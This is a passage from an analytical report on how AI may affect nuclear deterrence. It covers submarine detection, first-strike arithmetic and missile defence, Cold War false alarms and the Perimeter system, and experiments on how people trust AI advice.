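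Other sensors seem unlikely to change this soon. A shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10–20 cm, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look, but at 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres a submarine produces no detectable waves. Magnetic sensors now have a range of a few hundred metres. Fetter and Sankaran think quantum versions, which exploit the sensitivity of single particles, could in theory reach several kilometres and perhaps 10. American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres while staying within missile range of Russia. Scanning that area once a day with reliable 5 km sensors would take 10,000 aerial drones in constant flight or 100,000 underwater ones. Submarines could also release magnetic decoys.

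Hunting is more plausible in the confined waters near Russia and China, where both countries protect their missile submarines with aircraft, ships and seabed sensors. Stefanick calculates that ten American attack submarines searching for five missile submarines would have a 77% chance of finding all five in 180 days, or about 95% for each one, but only about a 10% chance of finding all five in 60 days. The United States had 50 attack submarines in 2022, divided about evenly between the Atlantic and the Pacific, so ten would be a large share of either fleet, and the navy would badly need them elsewhere in a war over Taiwan.

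The alternative is to follow each submarine from when it leaves port, beginning in peacetime. The US Navy did this to Soviet submarines in the Cold War, and one admiral later recalled being able to account for every one of them. This is good evidence that a submarine force is not automatically safe. But the Soviet boats were much noisier than their pursuers, and Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. Snyder and Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), object more narrowly that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for judging American missile submarines vulnerable.

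To trail a missile submarine, an underwater drone would have to match its speed and endurance, and Fetter and Sankaran think only a nuclear-powered drone could. Several slower drones could locate a submarine together by comparing bearings, but they would have to communicate, which could reveal their presence.

AI plays a smaller part in finding submarines than popular predictions suggest. With enough training data, neural networks can classify sounds better than older methods, but their performance still drops as the signal fades into the background noise. Stefanick notes that even with unlimited computing power, tracking software can lose its targets once false alarms become too dense. AI may also help navies hide their submarines more than it helps others find them. A navy defending its own waters can record them continuously with fixed sensors, and it knows which of its own vessels made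 which sound, so it can train better software than an intruder can. Fake submarine noises are also easy to make. The weakness of this argument is that it relies on defences whose quality outsiders cannot check. For instance, a Russian design bureau advertises an underwater drone that imitates a submarine and has a range of 1,400 km, but nobody has independently confirmed how well it works.

### Why 95% is not enough

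A first strike succeeds only if very little survives it. If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, the chance of destroying all of them is about 0.6% (0.95^100), and on average five survive. Reaching the π of 70% in the earlier example would require a 99.6% chance of destroying each launcher.

The outcomes would probably be correlated. If one kind of decoy fooled the attacker's software everywhere, all the launchers might survive together. At the extreme, a strike with the same 95% rate would destroy all 100 launchers in 95 cases out of 100 and none in the other five. The average number of survivors would still be five, but the chance of destroying every launcher would be 95% instead of 0.6%. The attacker could not learn from peacetime tests whether its failures would be independent or correlated.

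### Missile defence against the survivors

Missile defence makes a first strike more likely to succeed because it has to stop only the missiles that the strike missed. Mother Jones (2006) carried this argument about the American system, saying it could never stop a full-scale attack but might stop a few surviving missiles. Suppose a defence stops 80% of incoming warheads. If an opponent fired all 100 of its missiles, each with one warhead, about 20 warheads would get through. If each missile had only a 5% chance of surviving a first strike, an average of five would survive and one warhead would get through. The chance that none got through would be 37%, compared with 0.6% without the defence. Putting three warheads on each missile would cut the 37% to about 8%.

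The table applies the same assumptions, with one warhead per missile, to arsenals of different sizes.

| Launchers | Average survivors of a 95% strike | Chance that none survives | Chance that nothing gets through an 80% defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 400 | 20 | about 1 in 800 million | 2% |

AI could help a defence to tell warheads from decoys and to assign interceptors faster than people can. It has less effect on the number of interceptors needed. Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence programme, includes satellites meant to ram missiles while their engines are still burning. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that such a system would need from several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and that satellites would need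 regular replacement as they fall out of orbit. They explain that the length of time a missile's engines burn is a key factor in the number. A short burn leaves only the nearest interceptors in range, and better software does not change that. They add that Russia and China could easily deploy effective countermeasures.

The most direct challenge to these estimates concerns cost. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that surveillance satellites, space-based defences and better guidance all rely on known technology that is just too expensive or slow to build in the necessary numbers. If AI automated most of the research, engineering and production, it could cut unit costs by orders of magnitude. Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could attempt this, and expects AI that can automate much of software and design work in the mid-2030s. That date already looks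 late for software, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories.

The argument is persuasive about satellites, where cost has been a barrier, but weaker about decoys and disguised trucks, because AI would make those cheaper too. Much would therefore depend on whether one state gained a long lead before the other could respond. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) treats such a lead as the central danger. An opponent would have some warning, because it could watch thousands of satellites launch.

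### Why small arsenals are more exposed

Glaser explains that during the Cold War most analysts expected any advanced country to be able to keep a survivable force. Tens or low hundreds of warheads could inflict catastrophic damage, so a large arsenal could lose nearly everything and still deter, but a small one could not. To have a 70% chance of preventing any retaliation from 20 launchers, an attacker needs a 98.2% chance of destroying each one, or 91% if its missile defence stops 80% of the missiles that survive. Improvements in tracking that would hardly matter against Russia could therefore matter a great deal against North Korea, which also has fewer roads on which to hide launchers.

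China is the best-studied case. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu modelled a Soviet first strike on China in 1984 and American ones in 2000 and 2010, and found that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured" in all three cases. Wu had earlier judged, in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces* (2011), that China's Type 094 missile submarines were noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. Later versions are probably quieter, according to Chinese sources that Stefanick cites.

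These results describe a much smaller force than China has now. Satellite images published in 2021 revealed three large silo fields, each able to hold scores of intercontinental missiles (Wieninger, 2025, *China's Nuclear Rise*). In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected China's deliverable warheads to double from about 350 to 700 within a few years, and quoted a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. Silos are easy to find, so AI hardly affects them, but an attacker would have to destroy every one. In a talk summarised by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2019), Wu had already argued that the United States was highly unlikely to push China's deterrent below its 2010 level.

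A vulnerable arsenal can still deter an enemy who cannot be confident of complete success. Wu writes in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that China has relied on this "first strike uncertainty". In the table's most favourable case for the attacker, with 20 launchers and a good missile defence, there is still an 18% chance that at least one nuclear warhead gets through. Few political aims would seem worth that risk in peacetime, but it might look more tolerable to a leader who believed that the other side was about to fire anyway.

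### Acting on feared vulnerability

Neither government knows the true value of π. The attacker relies on tests and models that may overstate how well its systems work. If the Air Force's figures applied to a strike on 20 launchers, planners would expect two to survive when 15 would. The defender knows its own hiding places and can count the enemy's satellites, but it can only guess at the enemy's software, and a cautious staff will assume that secret programmes work. A state may therefore disperse its weapons early, adopt launch on warning or delegate authority to fire in response to a capability that its opponent does not have.

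Some Chinese strategists already fear that the United States could destroy China's small force of intercontinental missiles, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018). China's missile submarines add a further risk because they carry nuclear weapons outside Chinese territory, where foreign navies and their uncrewed vehicles can follow and attack them with conventional weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) suggests that better submarine hunting could press Beijing to reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. China's rivals might then hunt the submarines harder.

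China's history gives reason to doubt that vulnerable states always react this way. If Wu is right, its leaders lived for decades with a deterrent that would have failed Western standards, and they put political control of the weapons ahead of survivability. China has since built the silos. Fear of American sensors and missile defences could explain that change, but so could greater wealth and ambition.

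## The record of automated warning and launch systems since the Cold War

Governments began automating parts of their nuclear systems in the 1960s, long before machine learning was practical. The history of those systems shows what officers have done when a screen showed an attack, and what governments built when they feared they would be unable to retaliate. It does not show how many missiles a sensor network would find.

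### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, watches for missiles using satellites that detect the heat of their engines and radars that track them in flight. In 1980 its computers processed most of this data and sent the results to three other command posts, including those at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and some radars also sent data directly to those posts. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, described three levels of conference call for judging a warning. Duty officers held the lowest, senior officers joined the middle one, and the president joined the highest. In the 18 months to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine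 calls about odd sensor readings or adjustments to the sensors, and 147 about possible threats to North America. Four warnings reached the middle level and none reached the highest.

One of the four came on 9 November 1979, when screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff were testing the computers with software that simulated an attack, and it crossed into the live display. Newspapers had reported that somebody loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the display was convincing because it showed the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

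Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a declassified White House file, contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account to President Carter. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally but showed no launches, and that radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine-launched missiles on the display. In less than six minutes they concluded that the attack was not real. By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote in a memoir that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone of 250 missiles, then 2,200, and was within a minute of calling Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, so the details are second-hand.

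A faulty circuit caused the false alarms of June 1980. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent other command posts messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June the circuit, which cost 46 cents, began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. SAC's display showed two missiles and then 200, and SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Officers concluded within minutes that the data were false, because no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and each post saw different ones. NORAD's own screens, which received the data by another route, showed nothing wrong. Engineers then installed a program to catch the error if it recurred. Three days later it did, the program failed to detect it, and the bomber crews started their engines again, according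 to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 came from errors in testing and message formatting, on which any new AI component would also depend, and not from sensors mistaking something harmless for a missile. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, attributed the errors to faulty procedures and insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD moved software testing to a separate site at a cost of $16 million and changed the format of the line checks. Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a talking paper for the Joint Chiefs, records a further change, under which SAC would not ready its bombers until NORAD expressed some confidence in the warning or the sensors confirmed it directly.

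In both NORAD false alarms, officers could compare NORAD's processed picture with data that had never passed through its computers, and they noticed when the two disagreed. Designers now want to merge such data. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that combines data from satellites, radar and other sources and finds connections that analysts might miss. Such a tool could well reduce ordinary errors. But if it also smoothed out contradictions between sources, or if officers stopped looking at the raw feeds, they would lose the clue that ended both alarms. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, adds in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they are looking at.

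### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning satellite system, Oko, reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the satellite control centre that night. Chatham House, a British research institute, has reconstructed what he did, largely from his own interviews. He first checked the readings from other satellites, which matched. The system gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because that rating should not have been possible in those conditions. Operators using the satellites' optical equipment could not confirm the missiles, and no radar had confirmed them either. Petrov also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles from a single base. He reported a false alarm to his superiors, although he later put the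 odds that it was false at about even. The cause was sunlight reflected onto the satellites' infrared sensors.

Some of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm came from outside the system. He was an engineer who had spent weeks debugging the main computer, and he knew that the service had rushed Oko into use. The designers were proud that a computer assessed the signals instead of people. Programmers could have written a rule that five missiles make an unlikely first strike, but as Chatham House notes, they cannot foresee every situation that needs such a rule. Petrov's reasoning also had limits. The false attack on American screens in 1979 was enormous, so by his reasoning it would have looked like a real first strike. A real attack meant only to kill the leadership might involve very few missiles, and an officer who reasoned as Petrov did could dismiss it.

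Petrov's importance is disputed. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, says that the satellites were still in trial operation and that a duty officer's job was to pass on the alarm, which a higher centre would check against other sensors before anyone informed the leadership. It adds that Petrov's story changed between interviews. The account relies heavily on one retired general and is openly hostile to Western coverage, but it is right that Petrov could not have launched anything, and he never claimed otherwise.

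How close the alarm came to causing war depends on what Soviet leaders would have done with a confirmed warning. Acton dates a Soviet launch-on-warning option to the early 1970s, while Chatham House believes that the posture in 1983 was to launch under attack, meaning only after the first warheads had landed. If Chatham House is right, a confirmed alarm would probably have produced at most a preliminary command, which made the missile forces ready to receive a launch order. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, thought that leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. The evidence on doctrine favours the view that they would have waited, but doctrine is an uncertain guide to what an ailing and frightened leadership would have done that autumn.

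### Project RYaN

Part of that fear came from the KGB, the Soviet security service. In 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, began Project RYaN, named from the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack, to detect preparations for an American first strike. Officers abroad had to watch for signs such as lights burning late in defence ministries and unusual drives for blood donors. A computer model compared Soviet with American strength. According to a 1990 report by the US president's intelligence advisory board, the model used some 40,000 weighted factors and set the American score at 100. Soviet leaders felt safe if their own country scored at least 60. By 1984 the Soviet score was about 45, and the model's users regarded 40 as critical.

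RYaN is the closest precedent for software that infers an opponent's intentions, and it had two faults that faster computers would not fix. Its score measured relative power, which is a poor guide to whether anyone plans to attack. The reports fed into it were also unreliable. Chatham House describes them as often inflated and says they created demand for still more reports. Officers who knew what Moscow was looking for had good reason to report it, whatever they believed. An AI system that read millions of messages and images instead of a few hundred reports could have the same fault if its designers chose the signals on the assumption that an attack was coming. It would also have no real first strikes to check its weights against.

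Historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took the threat of war in 1983. American intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that Moscow did not genuinely fear imminent war. The 1990 board thought this was a serious misjudgement and that relations may have been "on a hair trigger". The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reported the board's findings when the document became public after a 12-year legal effort. The Soviet Union did not attack even though the model's score fell well below the supposed safety line, so leaders apparently treated the model as one source of worry among several.

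### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that American missiles would kill them before they could order retaliation. In late 1983, the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes. The Soviet Union developed the Perimeter launch system in the 1980s in response.

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by their light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure.
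3. If the sensors found them, the system tried to contact the General Staff.
4. If no answer came, launch authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. Those officers could fire special rockets that flew over the country, transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Horowitz notes that specialists disagree about how the system functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The main dispute is over the fourth step. In interviews for the Pentagon in the early 1990s, Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired missile forces general, described a system that could fire on sensor readings alone, even if every command post had been destroyed. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said that engineers had proposed full automation but the high command had rejected it. The National Security Archive calls the system semi-automatic. This description is better supported, since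 most accounts put officers in the bunker, but only Russian documents could settle the matter, and Russia has released none.

The reasons for building Perimeter are clearer than how it works. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, argued that it made the world safer, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait instead of firing on an ambiguous warning. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could not deter other states, and the aim seems to have been to reassure its own leaders. Yarynich's argument is strong, but it depends on the duty officers receiving authority only if the leadership was dead, and not merely cut off. Blair was uneasy that so much automation left the launch order to a few people.

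The Soviet Perimeter system needed to detect explosions, which are very hard to fake, before it would activate, so it could not have acted on the false alarm of 1983. A successor that used machine learning to predict an attack, or to judge from communications traffic whether the leaders were still alive, would be faster but would lose that protection. Perimeter fits Horowitz's argument that insecure states take greater risks, although Soviet commanders, who feared a surprise attack, still seem to have kept people in the final step of a launch.

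### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The nuclear cases all ended without a launch. The best-documented case of automation killing people by mistake involved the American Patriot air-defence system during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery queried the aircraft's identification equipment but got no reply, probably because the equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the crew's training had stressed quick reaction and trust in the system over recognising false alarms. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew could not see the wider airspace. The board thought the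 computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed if the crew had waited.

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Reportedly, a commander had ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire, and they fired because they were in automatic mode.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot had operated largely automatically, a design suited to heavy missile attacks, and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. But Iraq fired few ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, batteries had potentially millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody. The same arithmetic applies to false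 alarms in nuclear warning. The task force recommended involving operators more, and changing software, displays and training to make that possible.

In the Tornado case a person decided to fire, which matters for any policy that relies on keeping a human in control. The crew had one source of information, had been trained to believe it, and had a minute to think. Experiments can test whether such conditions reliably produce automation bias, but the inquiries leave little doubt that they contributed to the decision to fire.

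### Human judgement or layers of checks

One interpretation of this history is that people kept machine errors from causing a nuclear war. Brown took something like this view, assuring Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. Hart and Goldwater likewise concluded that people had corrected the electronic failure and that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war. The rival interpretation is that several layers of checks prevented war and no individual was indispensable.

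The American documents support the second reading more strongly. In 1979 and 1980, officers in several places independently reached the same conclusion because each had some information that the faulty computer had not affected. Even in 1983, at least three levels of command above Petrov's centre could have recognised the error. People without such support have done badly. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet air defence mistook a Korean airliner for an American spy plane. Ground controllers had confused the two on radar, and a fighter pilot who saw flashing lights on the aircraft shot it down on orders, killing all 269 people aboard. People made judgements throughout, but nobody involved had the information or the freedom to stop the attack.

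The layers were made of people, though, and worked only because those people did not feel bound to accept the computer's output. They also had time, though often not much. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine. Odom, then Brzezinski's military assistant, later wrote of wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). After the alarms of June 1980, Odom's *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* recommended building forces and command posts that could survive an attack, so that a president could respond later instead of within the few minutes NORAD provided. That would have made all warning errors less dangerous, including unforeseen ones.

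The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured by the layers of protection. In the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the same false alarms could have been much more perilous during Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis, and officials learned little because they blamed cheap chips and careless individuals instead of how they had designed the system. Frequent false alarms can also wear down the people who must judge them, and Brown worried in 1980 that staff might ignore a real alarm. GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events were continuing despite the engineering fixes.

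### The missing disasters

Every nuclear alarm on record ended safely, but this may be weak evidence that the risk was low. The four American warnings that reached the middle level in 1979 and 1980 and the Soviet alarm of 1983 make five serious cases. If each had carried a 45% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 5% chance of all five ending safely (0.55^5). Five safe outcomes therefore cannot rule out a risk that any government would find intolerable, though they are also compatible with a chance of one in a million.

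The record would contain no full nuclear war whether the world had been safe or lucky, because if any of these alarms had led to one, there might have been no Senate investigation and no historians to compare the documents. Statisticians call this survivorship bias. How each alarm unfolded is more informative than its outcome, because it shows how many checks remained when somebody stopped it. In 1979, officers ended the alarm two levels short of a decision by Carter, counting the decision itself as a level, whereas in Gates's account Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter.

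Secrecy also hides cases. The public learned only in 2012 of a six-second false alarm on 28 May 1980, during which one post's display showed 9,000 missiles. Far less is known about Soviet failures, and almost nothing about those of other nuclear states. The Patriot record has fewer of these gaps because the errors had visible victims and allies demanded explanations. It shows that checks do sometimes fail, but a battery defending itself in a war is a poor guide to how often a national command's checks would fail.

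### How machine learning changes the lessons

The older systems followed rules that engineers had written. For instance, NORAD's satellites produced heat readings that staff compared with those of known Soviet missiles. When such a system failed, investigators could usually find a particular cause, like sunlight on a sensor, although the chip they suspected in 1980 never failed again in tests. A neural network's error may not come from any one part of the network. Its developers can retrain it with the troublesome case added to the data, but they cannot easily be sure that the next unusual reflection will not cause the same mistake, or that retraining has not created a new one.

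Early-warning systems have recorded thousands of harmless events and decades of missile tests, so software can learn to distinguish a launch from something that merely resembles one. In 2024 Northrop Grumman, an American arms company, was developing a program of this kind for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. Such a program could plausibly have prevented the Soviet alarm of 1983. The records contain no nuclear attack, however, so software that judges whether launches amount to an attack has to learn from simulations, which reflect what planners expect an attack to be. It might well have rated the five missiles reported in 1983 as unlikely to be an attack, but it might also have rated the display of November 1979 as very likely to be one, because that display was itself a planner's simulation.

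More reliable warning systems could also weaken the human checks on them. Horowitz points out that a government that trusted its warning algorithms completely might cut the number of watch officers or remove them altogether. Any officers who remained would see few errors to practise on, whereas those of 1979 and 1980 dealt with several odd readings every day.

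## Wargames and experiments with people who use AI advice

Researchers can partly test whether officers would go on questioning a warning system that is nearly always right. They give people a computer adviser, control when it is wrong, and watch who follows it. Such studies look for automation bias and for its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado is a real example of automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion. The crew of this American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

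### Experiments on automation bias

Early experiments with simple computer aids support the worry that a reliable system makes its users less careful. Horowitz cites a 1999 study in which the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people do a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect aid. The people without the aid did better. Those who had it missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and completely reliable instruments. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote, people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

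Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a military task to a much larger sample of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of their wings and tails, and practised five times with feedback. They then judged ten aircraft under a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds an adviser recommended an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. Its advice was wrong about half the time.

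Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background switched their answer after 20% of the AI's recommendations. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that novices are slightly averse to AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

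The curve is real, but how often people switched answers is a poor measure of over-reliance. The most knowledgeable people switched less than the novices, so by this measure they would look like the most averse group. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background were more often right when they changed their answers, which is better evidence that knowledgeable people used the advice well. Few participants were at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The advice was also no better than guessing on average, because it was right about half the time in a choice between two answers. Trusting it more would not have helped, so the experiment cannot show the harm of too little trust.

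In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's answer against the guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of cases and the survey group in 9.0%, including rounds in which the AI was right. Counting only rounds in which it was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

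The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched after 8.5% of recommendations from a tested adviser and 4.6% from one still in training, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. The young civilians switched about equally often for tested advisers and those still in training. The cadets' result is encouraging because it suggests that future officers can adjust their trust to evidence of quality.

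It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the difference, and the cadets did score higher on AI background. But in the combined sample, only being a cadet predicted whether someone would follow wrong advice; AI background and practice scores did not. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, by which time chatbots had become familiar and people had seen them make mistakes. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

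Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure probably exaggerates the groups' distrust, because it counts everyone who received correct advice and kept their first answer, apparently including people whose first answer was already right. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of them, which makes about 1,580 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 1,592, so it cannot have excluded the many rounds in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

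### Officers and officials who distrust machines

Studies that ask people what they think of AI in high-level decisions tend to find that they are cautious. The Institute for Security and Technology ran a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command for the US State Department, described in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023). Players acted as national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. Successive rounds introduced AI that fused data, AI that advised on decisions, attacks on the advisory system, and AI that helped with targeting.

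The players trusted human sources more than machines. Some explained that officials learn how much to doubt a human intelligence report but not how much to doubt an algorithm. Policy specialists tended to distrust whatever they found hard to understand, and players often asked how they could know that an enemy had not corrupted the system's data. Others warned that people may overrate intelligence from human sources too. Some proposed moving money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems, so distrust of AI would not necessarily make a state less dangerous to its rivals.

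Wehsener and colleagues did not measure the gap in confidence, but they recommend that someone do so. They also think the result depended on who took part, because the players included AI researchers who knew which questions to ask. Without them, the other players might have accepted the AI's output more readily, or rejected it for worse reasons.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The survey used a conjoint design, in which participants judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Officers trusted AI more in strategic decisions when it was precise, served a non-lethal purpose, left some control with humans and operated under international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the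 mission. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. In *Trust but verify* (2024), Lushenko had concluded that service members generally question the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent. Both findings concern attitudes, and officers who favour oversight in a survey may still accept an AI recommendation when they are tired or under pressure.

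None of these military participants talked to a working language model. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) did use one, but with members of the public making a decision about charity. Participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would keep and how much they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money. This shows that people can like an adviser without following its advice, but it is weak evidence of how officers would judge a radar track, because giving to charity has no correct answer.

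### Why the findings seem to clash

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. The nuclear exercise and the war college survey recorded what people said about AI, while the aircraft experiments recorded whether people changed an answer. Someone who expresses doubts about machines in general can still accept a particular recommendation, especially with seven seconds to decide and no time to find another source.

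The tasks also differ. Identifying an aircraft from its wings is a narrow problem, and a person who has done badly in practice has good reason to want help. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after more than 25% of AI recommendations, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. A national security adviser judging an enemy's intentions has more confidence in their own expertise and more time to argue, and may have more to lose by following wrong advice from a machine.

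The same person can trust AI too much in one case and too little in another. They may follow a machine's bad advice on a blurred image and reject its good advice on a subject they think they understand. Kahn and colleagues conclude that training which reduces automation bias may not change algorithm aversion. Their aversion figure is flawed, but the conclusion is reasonable, because teaching people to doubt a machine does not teach them when to trust it.

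### Three stages of trust

Horowitz offers a different way to reconcile the findings. He predicts that officers will at first trust a system too much, out of enthusiasm, then too little (a "trust gap"), and finally about as much as it deserves (calibration). Union generals in the American Civil War showed a trust gap when they preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading and repeating ones that were already mature, which probably hurt the army's performance. Soldiers calling for air support have similarly said they prefer a crewed aircraft to a drone with identical capabilities.

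Horowitz presents the account as notional, and the aircraft experiments do not confirm it. In the nine-country survey, the least experienced people were averse to AI and the moderately experienced relied on it too much, which reverses Horowitz's first two stages. The survey compared different people at one moment, so it cannot confirm a sequence. Both could still be right, because Horowitz describes how an organisation's trust in one technology changes over years. An army might buy a system enthusiastically while its least experienced operators distrust it.

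The last stage is the most doubtful. In their 2023 paper, Horowitz and Kahn expected overconfidence to return in a more stable form once the technology matured. Older research on reliable aids supports that expectation better than it supports the idea that trust will stay matched to a machine's reliability, since people check a machine less when it is seldom wrong. Military staff also change posts regularly, and suppliers replace software. A crew that has learned the limits of one model might extend the same trust to its successor, which could fail in different ways.

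Horowitz considers the period of over-trust the most dangerous for crises, because militaries might then rely on algorithms for early warning, or take chances because they believe AI has given them a surveillance advantage. The table helps to show why, using the detector from the earlier example. It compares how likely officers would think an attack was after an alarm if they believed the detector gave a tenth as many false alarms as it does, or ten times as many.

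| False-alarm rate that officers believe | Alarm on a quiet day (prior chance of attack 1 in 10,000) | Alarm in a severe crisis (prior chance 1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (over-trust) | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 (accurate) | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 (under-trust) | 1% | 50% |

Over-trust alone can thus make a state cross a threshold of 0.3 on a quiet day. Officers who under-trust the AI would wait on a quiet day, and also in a crisis if their threshold was 0.8. They might therefore fail to respond to a real attack, which matters for deterrence, but they would be less likely to start a war by mistake. For this reason, Horowitz allows that a small trust gap could be a useful hedge in missile warning.

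Distrust can also be dangerous. If AI correctly identified a false alarm and officers ignored it, they would lose the extra minutes and the reassurance that were the best reasons for adopting it. The loss would be worst in a state that had already dismissed the analysts or shut down the older equipment that the software replaced. Horowitz also thinks the overall danger depends on the pace of technical progress. If AI improves quickly, its faults may disappear before they do harm, and if it improves slowly, cautious militaries may not deploy it. The danger is greatest when a system is good enough to inspire enthusiasm but still unreliable.

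### Wargames with AI on both sides

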